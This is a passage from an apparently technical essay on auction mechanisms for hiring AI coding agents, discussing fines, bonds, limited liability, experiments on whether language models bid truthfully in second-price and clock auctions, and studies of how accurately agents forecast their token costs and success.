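The surplus also falls by $54, from agent 3's $129 to agent 1's $75. These figures match because a winner's true expected profit is its true surplus minus the best reported alternative. As long as the other reports are accurate, an overconfident winner bears the whole cost of displacing a better agent. The buyer gains from the mistake, receiving $129 instead of $110, while agent 3 misses out on its $19.

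Agent 1 reported honestly, and no other report would have looked better to it, so the allocation is wrong only because agent 1's belief is wrong. The fines give its owner a strong reason to correct that belief, but they apply only after the work, and only if agent 1 fails. Half the time it succeeds and makes the $51 it expected.

Underconfidence is harder to detect. If agent 3 estimated its chance of success at 0.7 instead of 0.9, its apparent surplus would be $87, and agent 2 would win. Choosing agent 2 would reduce the surplus by $19, but nobody would pay a fine, and agent 3 would not attempt the job that could have shown its estimate was wrong.

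Some errors don't change which agent wins the task. Agent 1, for example, would beat agent 3 only if it estimated its chance of success at more than about 0.76. But a given error matters more when the task is more valuable, because the mechanism multiplies each probability by *V*. An error of ten percentage points changes an agent's apparent surplus by $21 when a fix is worth $210. If the fix were worth $2,100, the same error would change it by $210, which is more than any of these agents spends on an attempt.

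### Using other parties' estimates

Ramchurn and colleagues criticise Porter's mechanism for assuming that agents can measure their own success probabilities accurately. They imagine a rendering company that considers its images good enough for a feature film when the client does not. In their own mechanism, every agent reports an estimate of every agent's chance of success, including its own. It then combines the estimates for each agent into one figure, called trust, for example with a weighted average.

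This could correct agent 1's mistake. If agents 2 and 3 both put agent 1's chance of success at 0.5, the equally weighted average would be two-thirds, and agent 1's apparent surplus would be $110. Agent 3 would then win, provided all three agreed on the chances of agents 2 and 3. But if the agents were near-copies of one model and shared agent 1's overconfidence, the average would stay close to 1 and agent 1 would still win.

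Asking agents about their rivals also gives them a reason to run those rivals down. Ramchurn and colleagues describe two agents that can attempt a job at no cost. Scaled up to a job worth $100, their example has these estimates:

| | First agent's chance | Second agent's chance |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's estimate | 60% | 100% |
| Second agent's estimate | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 80% |

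The second agent should win. But if the first agent reports that the second has no chance of succeeding, the second agent's average falls to 30% and the first agent wins. A natural extension of Porter's payment rule would calculate *W* without the winner's estimates, which leaves only the second agent's 60% estimate of itself. The first agent would therefore expect to make $70 − $60 = $10, whereas it would have made nothing by reporting honestly.

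Ramchurn and colleagues remove this temptation by giving losers a stake in the result too. The winner receives *V* minus a fixed amount if it succeeds and pays that amount if it fails. The same rule sets each loser's payment, except that the winner's reported cost is subtracted. Every agent then expects to earn the total surplus minus an amount it cannot influence, so each earns the most when the best agent wins.

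The buyer may have to pay a lot for this agreement. If both agents' estimates always lie between 60% and 80%, the fixed amount can be $60. Each agent receives $40 on success and pays $60 on failure, so the buyer pays the two agents at most $40 in total on average. If estimates can be as low as 30%, the fixed amount has to fall to $30 to keep every agent willing to take part. With an 80% chance of success, the buyer would expect to pay $100 in total for a job with an expected value of $80.

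The argument also requires each agent to assume the others' estimates are true when choosing its own best report. Zhao and colleagues show that honest reporting is in general an equilibrium only if the combined figure changes linearly with each estimate when the others are fixed. A weighted average meets this condition but the median doesn't, although a buyer might prefer the median because one extreme estimate has little effect on it.

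### When one task depends on another

With a single task, honest reporting is an agent's best strategy even if its rivals' reports are false. But Porter and colleagues prove that when one task has to succeed before another can start, no mechanism for two or more agents can make honesty a dominant strategy while also always choosing the best assignment, protecting honest agents from an expected loss and protecting the buyer from any loss.

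Their proof uses an example in which a buyer wants a new feature worth $5. The existing code must be reorganised first, and the reorganisation has no value by itself. Agent A can reorganise the code for $2 and build the feature for $1, and it always succeeds. Agent B reports that it can reorganise the code for $1, but it would fail. Based on these reports, the best assignment gives the reorganisation to B and the feature to A. B then fails to reorganise the code, so A can't start on the feature.

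The mechanism cannot pay A anything in this case. If it did, an agent that couldn't build the feature could claim A's abilities, wait for B to fail, and then collect the money. That agent would earn nothing by reporting honestly, because no work would take place and the buyer would have no income to pay it with.

Suppose A reports that the reorganisation would cost it nothing and the feature would cost $4. The best assignment then gives both tasks to A. The mechanism must pay A at least $4, since an agent that really had those costs would otherwise lose money. A's true cost is $3, so it makes at least $1 by misreporting and nothing by being honest.

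Porter and colleagues offer a weaker solution, which bases each agent's payment on what all the agents actually complete. Honest reporting is then best for an agent whose rivals' reports are true. If B could do the reorganisation, A would receive $4 and B $2, so the buyer would pay $6 for a feature worth $5. If B fails, A has to pay $1 to cover B's wasted attempt, even though A reported honestly and did no work. B may have made its claim in good faith, so this solution depends on the other agents being accurate as well as honest.

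The buyer can also overpay for tasks that do not depend on each other. Suppose a project has two tasks and is worth something to the buyer only if both are done. Only agent A can do the first task, and only agent B can do the second. Either agent could block the whole project, so each can demand close to the project's full value, and the buyer pays about twice what the project is worth.

### Whether the fine is necessary

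A $110 fine is a lot for an agent to risk on a $60 attempt, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that very large payments and fines are a practical drawback. But dropping the fine from their mechanism would again give agents a reason to lie. If agent 1 knew its true chance of success was 0.5 and claimed certainty, it would receive $81 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average profit of $10.50 after its $30 cost. With the fine, it would lose $54 on average.

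A simpler auction gets agents to bid honestly without fines. Each agent bids a price that the buyer pays only if the agent succeeds, and the lowest bidder gets the job at the second-lowest price. An agent breaks even at *c*/*p*, its cost per success, and by the usual second-price argument, bidding this amount is its dominant strategy. The three agents therefore bid $60, $100 and $66.67.

Agent 1 wins this auction, although its surplus is the lowest of the three. The rule ranks agents by what they spend per success and leaves out what the buyer loses while the issue stays unfixed. This works if the buyer can try again at no further loss and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Agent 1 would then need two attempts on average and spend $60 per fix, less than agent 3's $66.67. But an agent that has misunderstood a bug once may well misunderstand it again, which would make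 repeated attempts cost more than this calculation suggests.

Porter and colleagues suggest that payments and fines could be smaller if the buyer can verify costs after the work, which token logs might make possible. For example, the buyer could reimburse agent 3's $60 and then give it a tenth of the profit or loss it would otherwise have made. Agent 3 would make $4 on success and lose $17 on failure, and honest reporting would still be its best strategy. But it would also bear only a tenth of any waste, so an agent's owner that earned a margin of more than 10% on tokens could profit by wasting them.

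### Agents that can walk away

A fine has no effect if the agent's owner can refuse to pay it. Suppose an agent's cost is equally likely to be $40 or $160, and it finds out which only after winning. If it has to finish the job, its break-even bid is $100. If it can quit without penalty, it finishes when the cost is $40 and quits when the cost is $160. At any price between $40 and $160, its average profit is half the difference between the price and $40. Its break-even bid therefore falls to $40, and it finishes half the jobs it wins.

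Suppose a fix is worth $200 and a rival would certainly deliver it for $90. The agent that can quit wins and finishes half the time, at a cost of $40, so the average surplus is 0.5 × ($200 − $40) = $80, compared with $110 if the rival had won. Quitting is efficient when the fix would cost more than it is worth, such as $160 for a fix worth $150. But the agent compares its cost with the $90 it will receive, while the efficient decision depends on the $200 the fix is worth. A coding agent also usually spends money before it quits. If it had to spend $10 on tokens to discover its cost, its break-even bid would be $60.

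Economists have studied the same behaviour in construction firms, which can escape a loss through bankruptcy. Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003), in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, analyse a second-price auction among firms that have the same uncertain cost but different assets, where a firm can lose no more than it owns. Their formula gives these results for the $40-or-$160 job:

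| Assets at stake | Break-even bid | Lowest price at which the firm finishes a $160 job |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | $160 |
| $30 | $70 | $130 |
| $60 or more | $100 | $100 or less |

The auction selects the firm with the least to lose. Having more bidders makes this worse in the model, because it raises the chance that at least one of them has little to lose. If one firm in five has less than $60, such a firm wins 67% of auctions with five bidders and 89% of those with ten. All the firms have the same expected cost, so the model leaves out the main benefit of competition, the chance of attracting a cheaper bidder.

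Calveras and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 80,000 US contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects and liabilities of over $21 billion. They also describe a 1996 US government auction of radio frequencies in which bidders offered about $10 billion in total. The government let the winners delay payment and did not check their credit properly, and many later declared bankruptcy.

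A different auction format would not necessarily keep financially weak firms out. Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk (2009), in *Limited Liability and Mechanism Design in Procurement*, study mechanisms in which losers neither pay nor receive anything and the buyer cannot see the firms' assets. They prove that if firms report their assets truthfully, a weaker firm must be at least as likely to win as a stronger one. A weaker firm has less to lose from a bad outcome, so it will accept any price cut that a stronger firm would accept for a better chance of winning. At best, the buyer can make weak firms no more likely to win than strong ones, by giving every firm an equal chance at a fixed price.

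The second-price rule has a further weakness when contractors can quit. *Optimal Auctions of Procurement Contracts* (Birulin, 2014) considers contractors that know the cost of the first stage but learn the remaining cost only after completing it. A coding agent similarly spends tokens on a bug before it knows how long the fix will take. Suppose the first stage costs $18, the extra cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the buyer pays only for finished work. A contractor that had to finish would bid $68. One that can quit bids $60 and abandons 40% of its jobs. A contractor with a lower first-stage cost cuts its bid by more. If that cost is $8, the bid falls from $58 to $40.

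Birulin finds that, for many common distributions of the extra cost, the winner is more likely to default under the second-price rule than under pay-as-bid. Under the second-price rule, a rival's bid sets the price, so the price varies more from the winner's point of view, and the low prices cause more defaults than the high ones prevent. *Procurement contracts under limited liability* (Parlane, 2003) likewise finds that pay-as-bid has the lowest probability of bankruptcy among efficient auctions that pay only the winner. According to Birulin, buyers almost never use second-price auctions in procurement.

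### Deposits, bonds and penalties

The simplest remedy is a deposit that the winner forfeits if it quits. A $60 deposit would bring the agent's bid on the $40-or-$160 job back to $100 and ensure that it always finishes. In Birulin's example, a $32 default payment would raise the $18 contractor's bid from $60 to $68 and stop it from quitting. Birulin proves that under pay-as-bid, a suitable default payment eliminates default and minimises the buyer's expected cost, even though contractors bid more to allow for it. The proof assumes every contractor can afford the payment.

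A surety bond can help a contractor that has no money for a deposit. A specialist company, the surety, guarantees the work for a fee. If the contractor fails, the surety either helps finish the job or compensates the buyer. Ignoring interest, a $120 bond would be enough for the $40-or-$160 job even if the agent had no assets. The surety would charge $60 because it would have to pay out half the time. The agent would bid $100, and if it won at that price, it would have $40 left after the fee. That covers the job if it costs $40, and the surety adds the other $120 if it costs $160.

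US law requires such bonds on federal construction contracts above $100,000, usually for the full contract price. Calveras and colleagues argue that this can be excessive, because the surety has to set aside capital and the cost of doing so raises bids. In their simulations, the best bond size rises with the uncertainty of the project, the number of bidders and the cost of a bankruptcy. A bond equal to the price would be too small for the $40-or-$160 job, because the possible overrun is so large.

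Sureties examine a contractor's accounts and past jobs and charge weaker firms more. A surety for coding agents would have to estimate how often each agent fails on a given kind of issue, so the buyer would no longer need to.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests similar safeguards for AI agents that take on contracts. Agents could deposit computing resources and forfeit them if they break a contract, or their failures could be recorded publicly. An escrow account could also hold the reward until someone verifies the work. Escrow alone would not change the bids in the $40-or-$160 example, because the agent already receives nothing if it quits. The proposal adds a penalty on top of the lost reward, as MarketBench does for failed attempts, but leaves the size of the penalty to future work.

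Bidders could also choose their own penalties. In *Managing Project Failure Risk Through Contingent Contracts in Procurement Auctions* (Chen, Xu and Whinston, 2010), each supplier bids a price and a penalty it will pay if it fails. The buyer gives credit for a higher penalty, but each extra dollar of penalty earns less credit than the one before. A supplier does best by raising its penalty until the credit for another dollar equals its probability of failure. For example, if the buyer subtracts 10 × ln(1 + penalty) from the price when comparing bids, a supplier that fails half the time offers a penalty of $19, and one that fails a tenth of the time offers $99.

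The penalty thus shows how likely the supplier thinks it is to fail. An agent that fails half the time but believes it fails only a tenth of the time would also offer $99. An agent that never intended to pay might offer the same amount, unless the buyer collected the money in advance.

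## Whether language models bid truthfully when told their value

The mechanisms described so far assume that an agent finds and submits its best bid. A language model might not, even if it knew its cost exactly. Researchers have tested this by telling models what a prize is worth to them and asking them to bid for it. The models don't have to estimate the value, so in a second-price auction any bid that differs from it is a strategic mistake.

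In all of these experiments, the bidders are buyers. In most of them, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding your value is the dominant strategy, just as bidding your cost is in a second-price auction for work.

### Sealed bids

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions among three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Each agent's value was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $99. The researchers explained the rules in the prompt and told the agents to maximise their long-run profit. Each agent wrote a plan before each bid, saw all the bids afterwards, and could revise its approach over 15 rounds. The researchers ran the experiment five times.

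The models bid exactly their value in 22% of cases, less in 66% and more in 12%. Shah and colleagues compare this with a 1993 laboratory study by Kagel and Levin, in which 27% of people's bids were truthful and 67% were too high. The models were truthful about as often as people, but they usually bid too low instead of too high.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four models from different families in single auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. They compared sealed bids with a clock auction, in which the price rises in steps and bidders decide at each step whether to stay in. The table gives the average difference between bid and value.

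| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

These averages understate the errors, because bids above and below value cancel out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sealed bids, for example, were on average about $2 above or below its value.

Each model also wrote a short plan before bidding, and the plans suggest where the errors come from. GPT-4o, with a value of $34, wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90. This reasoning is sound when the winner pays its own bid, but in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding below value reduces the chance of winning without lowering the price.

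The models seem to apply this reasoning whatever the payment rule is. Zhu and colleagues also collected GPT-4o's plans from auctions in which the winner paid its own bid or the third-highest bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of pay-as-bid auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions. The largest errors came from plans that set no rule relating the bid to the value, or that picked an arbitrary fraction of the value. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a value of $17, described half as a good starting point and bid $8.50.

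### Why a clock is easier to play

In a clock auction for work, the buyer announces a high price and lowers it in steps until only one agent is willing to continue. Suppose an agent's cost is $6 and the price has reached $9. If it leaves now, it earns nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at $6, it may win at a profit and can't lose money. Once the price falls below $6, staying risks a loss with no chance of profit, so the agent should leave.

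The economist Shengwu Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where an agent might depart from the right strategy, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. A sealed second-price auction fails this test. An agent that bids its $6 cost may lose and make nothing, while an agent that bids $10 may win, be paid $14 and make $8. To see that $6 is still the better bid, the agent must compare the two bids against each bid the rival might make.

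GPT-4 agents bid much closer to their values in a clock auction than in a sealed-bid one. In a second set of auctions, Shah and colleagues gave the agents correlated values, each the sum of a component common to all three bidders and a private one. Agents bid exactly their value in 19% of sealed bids. In the clock auction, 70% of losing agents left within one price step of their value, as did 77% in a version that hid rivals' exits. This test is more lenient than requiring an exact match, but the average error also fell, from $6.26 with sealed bids to about $1.83 with the clock. Li had found a similar drop in people, from $6.52 to $2.48.

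The winner of a clock auction never reveals when it would have left, so these figures omit some errors. The clock can't have helped mainly by revealing information about rivals, since the version that hid their exits worked at least as well. The agents also didn't need to state the right rule. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's exits were on average $0.27 from its value when its plan included the rule to stay until the price reached that value, and $0.43 when it didn't.

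A clock auction needs many more model calls than a sealed one. If the price moves by $25 in steps of $0.50, each agent that stays to the end must make 50 decisions. The buyer could avoid most of these calls by asking each agent once for the price at which it would leave, but that would make the auction sealed again. Describing a clock without running one did not reproduce its benefits. When Shah and colleagues explained the sealed auction as if a clock were running, overbidding almost disappeared but underbidding grew, and the total squared error barely changed.

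### Explanations and restated rules

Other changes to the text worked better. Zhu and colleagues tried twenty additions or rewordings while keeping the sealed auction the same. The table shows six of them, with the average absolute difference between bid and value, pooled over the four models.

| Change to the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the agent wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
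| Explains that the bid decides whether you win, and others' bids decide what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Restates the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the agent to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two changes improved bidding in all four models. Both include the key step of Vickrey's argument, that the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. The evidence for them is fairly good but weakens after correcting for the twenty changes tested. Asking the models to reason more didn't work as well as telling them this fact. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43% but had no clear effect on the bids. Prompting the models to think about their rivals made them bid worse, presumably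 because the best bid doesn't depend on what rivals do.

A buyer can't tell from the agents' plans whether an explanation worked. The bids improved after the second explanation, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its main point.

Shah and colleagues measured fit with R², which equals 1 if every bid matches the bidder's value. Without help, GPT-4 agents scored 0.48. Walking them through what would happen if they raised or lowered their bid increased the score to 0.84, and telling them that bidding their value was best increased it to 0.95. The remaining errors came partly from agents testing the advice with small deviations. When the researchers instead told the agents that bidding half their value was best, the score fell to −0.83. Some agents raised their bids in later rounds but still bid too low. A dishonest platform could exploit this trust by advising agents to ask for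 less than their costs.

### Changing the model

The newest models that Zhu and colleagues tested made far fewer mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid exactly their value, so the explanations could not improve their bids. Over half of GPT-5's plans included a formal argument that truthful bidding was best. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 would therefore have eliminated an average underbid of $3.30 with no other change.

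Claude Sonnet 5 also bid its exact value under the usual description of the rule. But when the prompt restated the payment as a "price to win", its bids differed from its value by $8.70 on average. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the best strategy for the wrong auction, a pay-as-bid one, where each of three such bidders should bid two-thirds of its value. The average value was $24.50, so this mistake alone would lower the average bid by about $8. GPT-5 interpreted the same wording correctly. A test of one model under one description is therefore weak evidence about another model, or about the same model under another description.

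Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found a similar contrast between two of Meta's Llama models. Their auction, which they call VCG, was an ordinary second-price auction because it had a single item. The three bidders had values such as 40, 65 and 90. When its value was 90, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in one of 30, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100.

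The right bidder won every trial with both models, but the values were so far apart that the bidding errors didn't affect the outcome. If the runner-up bids 65, any bid from 75 to 100 wins and pays 65. If the runner-up's value had been 85, a bid of 75 would have given the item to the wrong bidder. Llama 3.1 8B's bids averaged only about 1 below its value, so it seems to have been imprecise rather than systematically cautious.

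Albayaydh and Zhao warn that an organisation could unknowingly change the incentive properties of its agents' negotiations by upgrading the model. The payment rule still offers the same incentives, but the upgrade changes how well the model responds to them. Either way, a platform should repeat its bidding tests whenever it changes a model.

The tests should also cover the software that reads the model's reply. Llama 4 Scout at first appeared less truthful than it was, because a program had taken the first number in its reasoning as its bid. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, found a comparable problem in six small open reasoning models. They told each model its value and the chance of winning with each of several bids, then asked it to choose the most profitable bid in a pay-as-bid auction. They scored the models on a scale where 0% matches a model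 without reasoning and 100% matches an exact calculation of the best bid. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 42% when the software requested an answer while the reasoning section was still open, and 84% when the software closed that section first.

The models also made real mistakes. With 768 tokens of reasoning, they often calculated that one bid was best and then chose another, usually the highest available. Wrong answers cost them 7–17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models recovered 91–100% of the calculator's advantage, for roughly a cent per decision. This matters for coding agents because a company that bids on thousands of issues might use a small, cheap model for bidding and save its best model for the work.

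### A claimed proof that VCG fails for language models

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that a language model has no single true valuation to report, because the same model may prefer different outcomes under different prompts. The thesis states a theorem that for any VCG mechanism with two or more such agents, there is some choice of prompts under which truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy.

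The thesis's proof that an agent gains by reporting the valuation it would have had under a different prompt relies on a reversed sign in the payment formula. In a VCG mechanism of this kind, an agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. The thesis does the subtraction in the opposite order, so the agent receives that amount instead.

Suppose two agents must choose between outcomes X and Y, which they value as follows.

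| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, under its actual prompt | $10 | $4 |
| First agent, under another prompt | $0 | $10 |
| Second agent | $8 | $0 |

If the first agent reports honestly, the mechanism chooses X, which has the higher total value. The second agent would have chosen X anyway, so the first agent pays nothing and gains $10. If the first agent instead reports the other prompt's valuation, the mechanism chooses Y, which costs the second agent $8. Under the thesis's formula, the first agent receives that $8 on top of the $4 it gets from Y, for a total of $12, so lying appears more profitable than honesty. Under the correct formula, it pays the $8 and ends up with −$4.

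The proof fails for any choice of numbers. Let *D* be how much more the agent truly values X than Y, and let *α* be how much more all the others together value X. With the correct sign, a false report that switches the outcome from X to Y lowers the agent's payoff by *D* + *α*. The mechanism chose X under the honest report because *D* + *α* was at least zero, so the false report can never help. This is the general VCG argument, and it holds for whatever valuation the agent has when it bids. If a prompt changes that valuation, it changes which report is honest, but honesty remains the best strategy.

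The theorem's premise also fits coding work poorly. Guo's running example is an assistant that interprets regulations for a company, its regulators and its auditors, and a prompt might well change which interpretation it favours. But an operator that pays $6 for tokens and receives $9 makes $3 whatever preferences the prompt describes. A prompt can make an agent run more tests and so raise the bill to $8, but the $8 is then a real cost, and the operator's best bid is still its cost.

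Prompts can still make an agent bid badly for its operator. Zhu and colleagues found that telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek risk made it bid $8.40 above its value on average. Even a risk-seeking bidder has no reason to do this if it knows its value, because truthful bidding is still its dominant strategy. Operators have good reason to test their prompts because they bear the loss.

Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms as the remedy. The clock experiments support this because clocks are easier to play, which is unrelated to changing preferences. If a prompt could change an agent's preferences partway through an auction, a clock would give the agent more opportunities to act inconsistently, and Guo's bound on this kind of error grows with the number of decisions. Guo also estimates that four models departed from the best available choice 13–22% of the time, but the estimates come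 from a general collection of games and from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and others of that generation.

### From buying to selling work

The incentives are exactly the same in auctions for work as in sales. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) states VCG directly for agents that report costs. If the buyer will pay at most $20, an agent with a $6 cost can afford a discount of up to $14, and the agent that offers the largest discount wins. This is equivalent to a sale, as in the experiments, in which the job is worth $14 to the agent. An agent that bids 10% below that value offers a $12.60 discount, so it asks $7.40 for work that costs it $6.

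None of these studies ran an auction for work, so it is unknown whether the models' mistakes carry over in the same way. A model that shades its bid to keep a profit margin would probably ask for more than its cost, while one that picks half its value as a convenient number might ask for half its cost and risk winning jobs at a loss. Claude Sonnet 5's response to the restated rule shows that equivalent descriptions can produce quite different bids.

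Bidding mistakes would do little harm to the allocation if every agent made the same one. If agents with costs of $6, $9 and $14 all ask for 10% more, the $6 agent still wins, and the buyer pays $9.90 instead of $9. When agents make different mistakes, a more expensive agent can win. An agent with a cost of $8 that adds 15% asks $9.20 and loses to a truthful agent with a cost of $9, so the work costs $1 more than it should. None of the studies tested VCG with several related issues.

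Many of the errors come from outdated models. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and both Llama models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and even GPT-5 has successors. The older results are a poor guide to how a leading model would bid under a clearly stated rule, though they may still apply to cheap bidding agents built on small models.

An operator can also avoid the problem by having the model state its expected cost and a short program submit that number as the bid, so the model never has to understand the auction. This works only when bidding the estimate is the right strategy. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the prize was worth the same to all the GPT-4 agents, but each saw that value with a random error of up to $20 in either direction. The agents bid roughly what they saw and suffered the winner's curse, with winners' profits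 falling as the number of bidders rose from two to six. A program that submitted their raw estimates would have had the same problem.

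## How well coding agents forecast their token use and success

If a program submits an agent's own estimate as its bid, any error in the estimate carries over to the bid. For a job that pays only on success, the agent has to forecast both what an attempt will cost and how likely it is to succeed. Researchers have compared both kinds of forecast with what happened when agents did the work.

### Token forecasts before the work

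*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model attempted every issue four times in the same scaffold. In separate runs, each model inspected the repository and forecast how many tokens it would read (input) and write (output) if it attempted the issue. It could search the code and run existing tests, but was told not to write a fix. The prompt included one worked example of a forecast.

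The agents' forecasts of their token use correlated only weakly with actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means its forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in the number it used. The highest correlation for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2. Gemini 3 Pro had much lower correlations for both.

Every model also tended to forecast too few tokens, especially input tokens. The worked example doesn't seem to cause this. Without it, most models stopped following the instructions, and the two that still complied, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated by more. Their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

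Some forecasting error is unavoidable, because an agent uses a different number of tokens each time it works on the same issue. The longest of the four runs on an issue used about twice as many tokens as the shortest on average, and up to 30 times as many. A risk-neutral bidder can ignore this variation, but it needs to know which issues take more tokens. The issue that used the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. Experts' ratings of how long a developer would need predicted agents' token use only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

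Input tokens are hard to forecast because an agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. If it opens a 20,000-token file with 50 steps left, that file adds a million input tokens. The agent would have to predict both what it will read and how many steps will follow.

Predicting cost also takes more than a token forecast, because providers charge much less for text the model has already processed. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens in runs of Kimi K3 but 51% of the cost. Bai and colleagues found that for Sonnet 4.5, already processed text was the largest cost even at the discounted rate.

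Forecasting itself costs money. GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on forecasting as on doing the task, Sonnet 4.5 spent 32%, and Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 each spent more than 200%. If five agents like Sonnet 4.5 bid on a job that costs $6 to do, they would spend a total of $9.60 on forecasts before any of them started work.

### Newer models and running time

Results from autumn 2026 point to the opposite bias, though in estimates of time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer models how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks in coding, computer use and research, then timed each model on the same tasks with no time limit.

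| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |

Running time depends on the speed of the provider's servers, so these models could overestimate their time and still underestimate their tokens. But a typical error of about a factor of three suggests that forecasting remains hard for leading models.

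The identical medians are a particular problem for an auction, which has to compare agents on the same job. Sol was usually much faster than Fable, but a buyer comparing their median forecasts would have seen no difference. A buyer could easily learn average differences like this from past runs, without asking the agents for forecasts.

### Forecasts during the work

Forecasts become more accurate once an agent has started work. *TokenCast*, by Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), is a statistical predictor trained on records of earlier runs. It estimates how much text the next stretch of work will add to the agent's history and in how many later steps the agent will reread that text. It revises its forecast after every call to the model. The table compares the average errors of TokenCast and the agents' own forecasts on SWE-bench Verified.

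| | Before the work | During the work | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, TokenCast | 144,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, own forecast | 152,000 tokens | 126,000 tokens | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, TokenCast | 192,000 tokens | 124,000 tokens | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, own forecast | 221,000 tokens | 173,000 tokens | 22% |

Part of the reduction in error is automatic, because the tokens an agent has already spent no longer need forecasting. Even so, the trained predictor's advantage comes almost entirely from evidence that appears during the run. Across six models and four benchmarks, its error was on average 2.2% higher than the best alternative method's before the work began, and 27.8% lower after calls had finished.

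The agents' stated ranges were also too narrow at the start. Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that would contain the actual token use 90% of the time. The agents' own ranges contained it 53% of the time before the work and 77% during it. TokenCast's ranges contained it 82% of the time before the work and 91% during it, while their average width fell from about 750,000 tokens to 380,000.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked models whether they could still finish within their budget. They recorded complete runs, then showed the same model each run up to successive points. At each point, the model had to estimate a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. On SWE-bench, the range contained the actual amount in 6.5% to 44% of cases where the run went on to succeed. Across all four test environments, every model underestimated what it still needed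 more often than it overestimated.

Seeing more of the run improved some models' yes-or-no judgements of feasibility and worsened others'. The score used gives equal weight to recognising feasible and impossible tasks. On SWE-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 39% on the first turn to 58% over all turns, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 41% to 51%. GPT-5.2 Instant's fell from 44% to 40%, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 48% to 35%. Opus succeeded on 72% of its runs, so answering "feasible" every time would have scored about 42% on the first turn, slightly above its actual 41%.

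Models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. A winning agent could use this rule to limit its losses, and an owner who knew the average saving could bid lower. But the model's warning that a particular issue is impossible comes long after the sealed bid for that issue is due.

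An agent could get some of this evidence earlier by trying the job before it bids. Smékal ran Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench issues 2,700 times in total, with different descriptions and reasoning settings. Predictions of an issue's cost based only on the other four issues had a median error of 161%. One trial run costing 11 cents reduced the median error to 36% and raised the correlation between predicted and actual costs of individual runs from 0.08 to 0.72. Ten trial runs reduced the median error only to 25%.

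But each trial was a complete attempt at the issue at a low reasoning setting. On four of the five issues, Kimi K3 succeeded in at least 98% of all runs, so the agent would usually have had a working patch before it bid. Its remaining cost, and therefore its best bid, would be close to zero. If every bidder ran a trial first, they would all do the job but only one would be paid. A trial run makes more sense for a company that wants to choose a reasoning setting or expects to repeat similar work.

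### Forecasts of success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose fixes often span several files. Before each attempt, a second copy of the model read the issue and the repository and estimated the chance of success. It could not run or change any code.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast | Ranking score |
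|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 |

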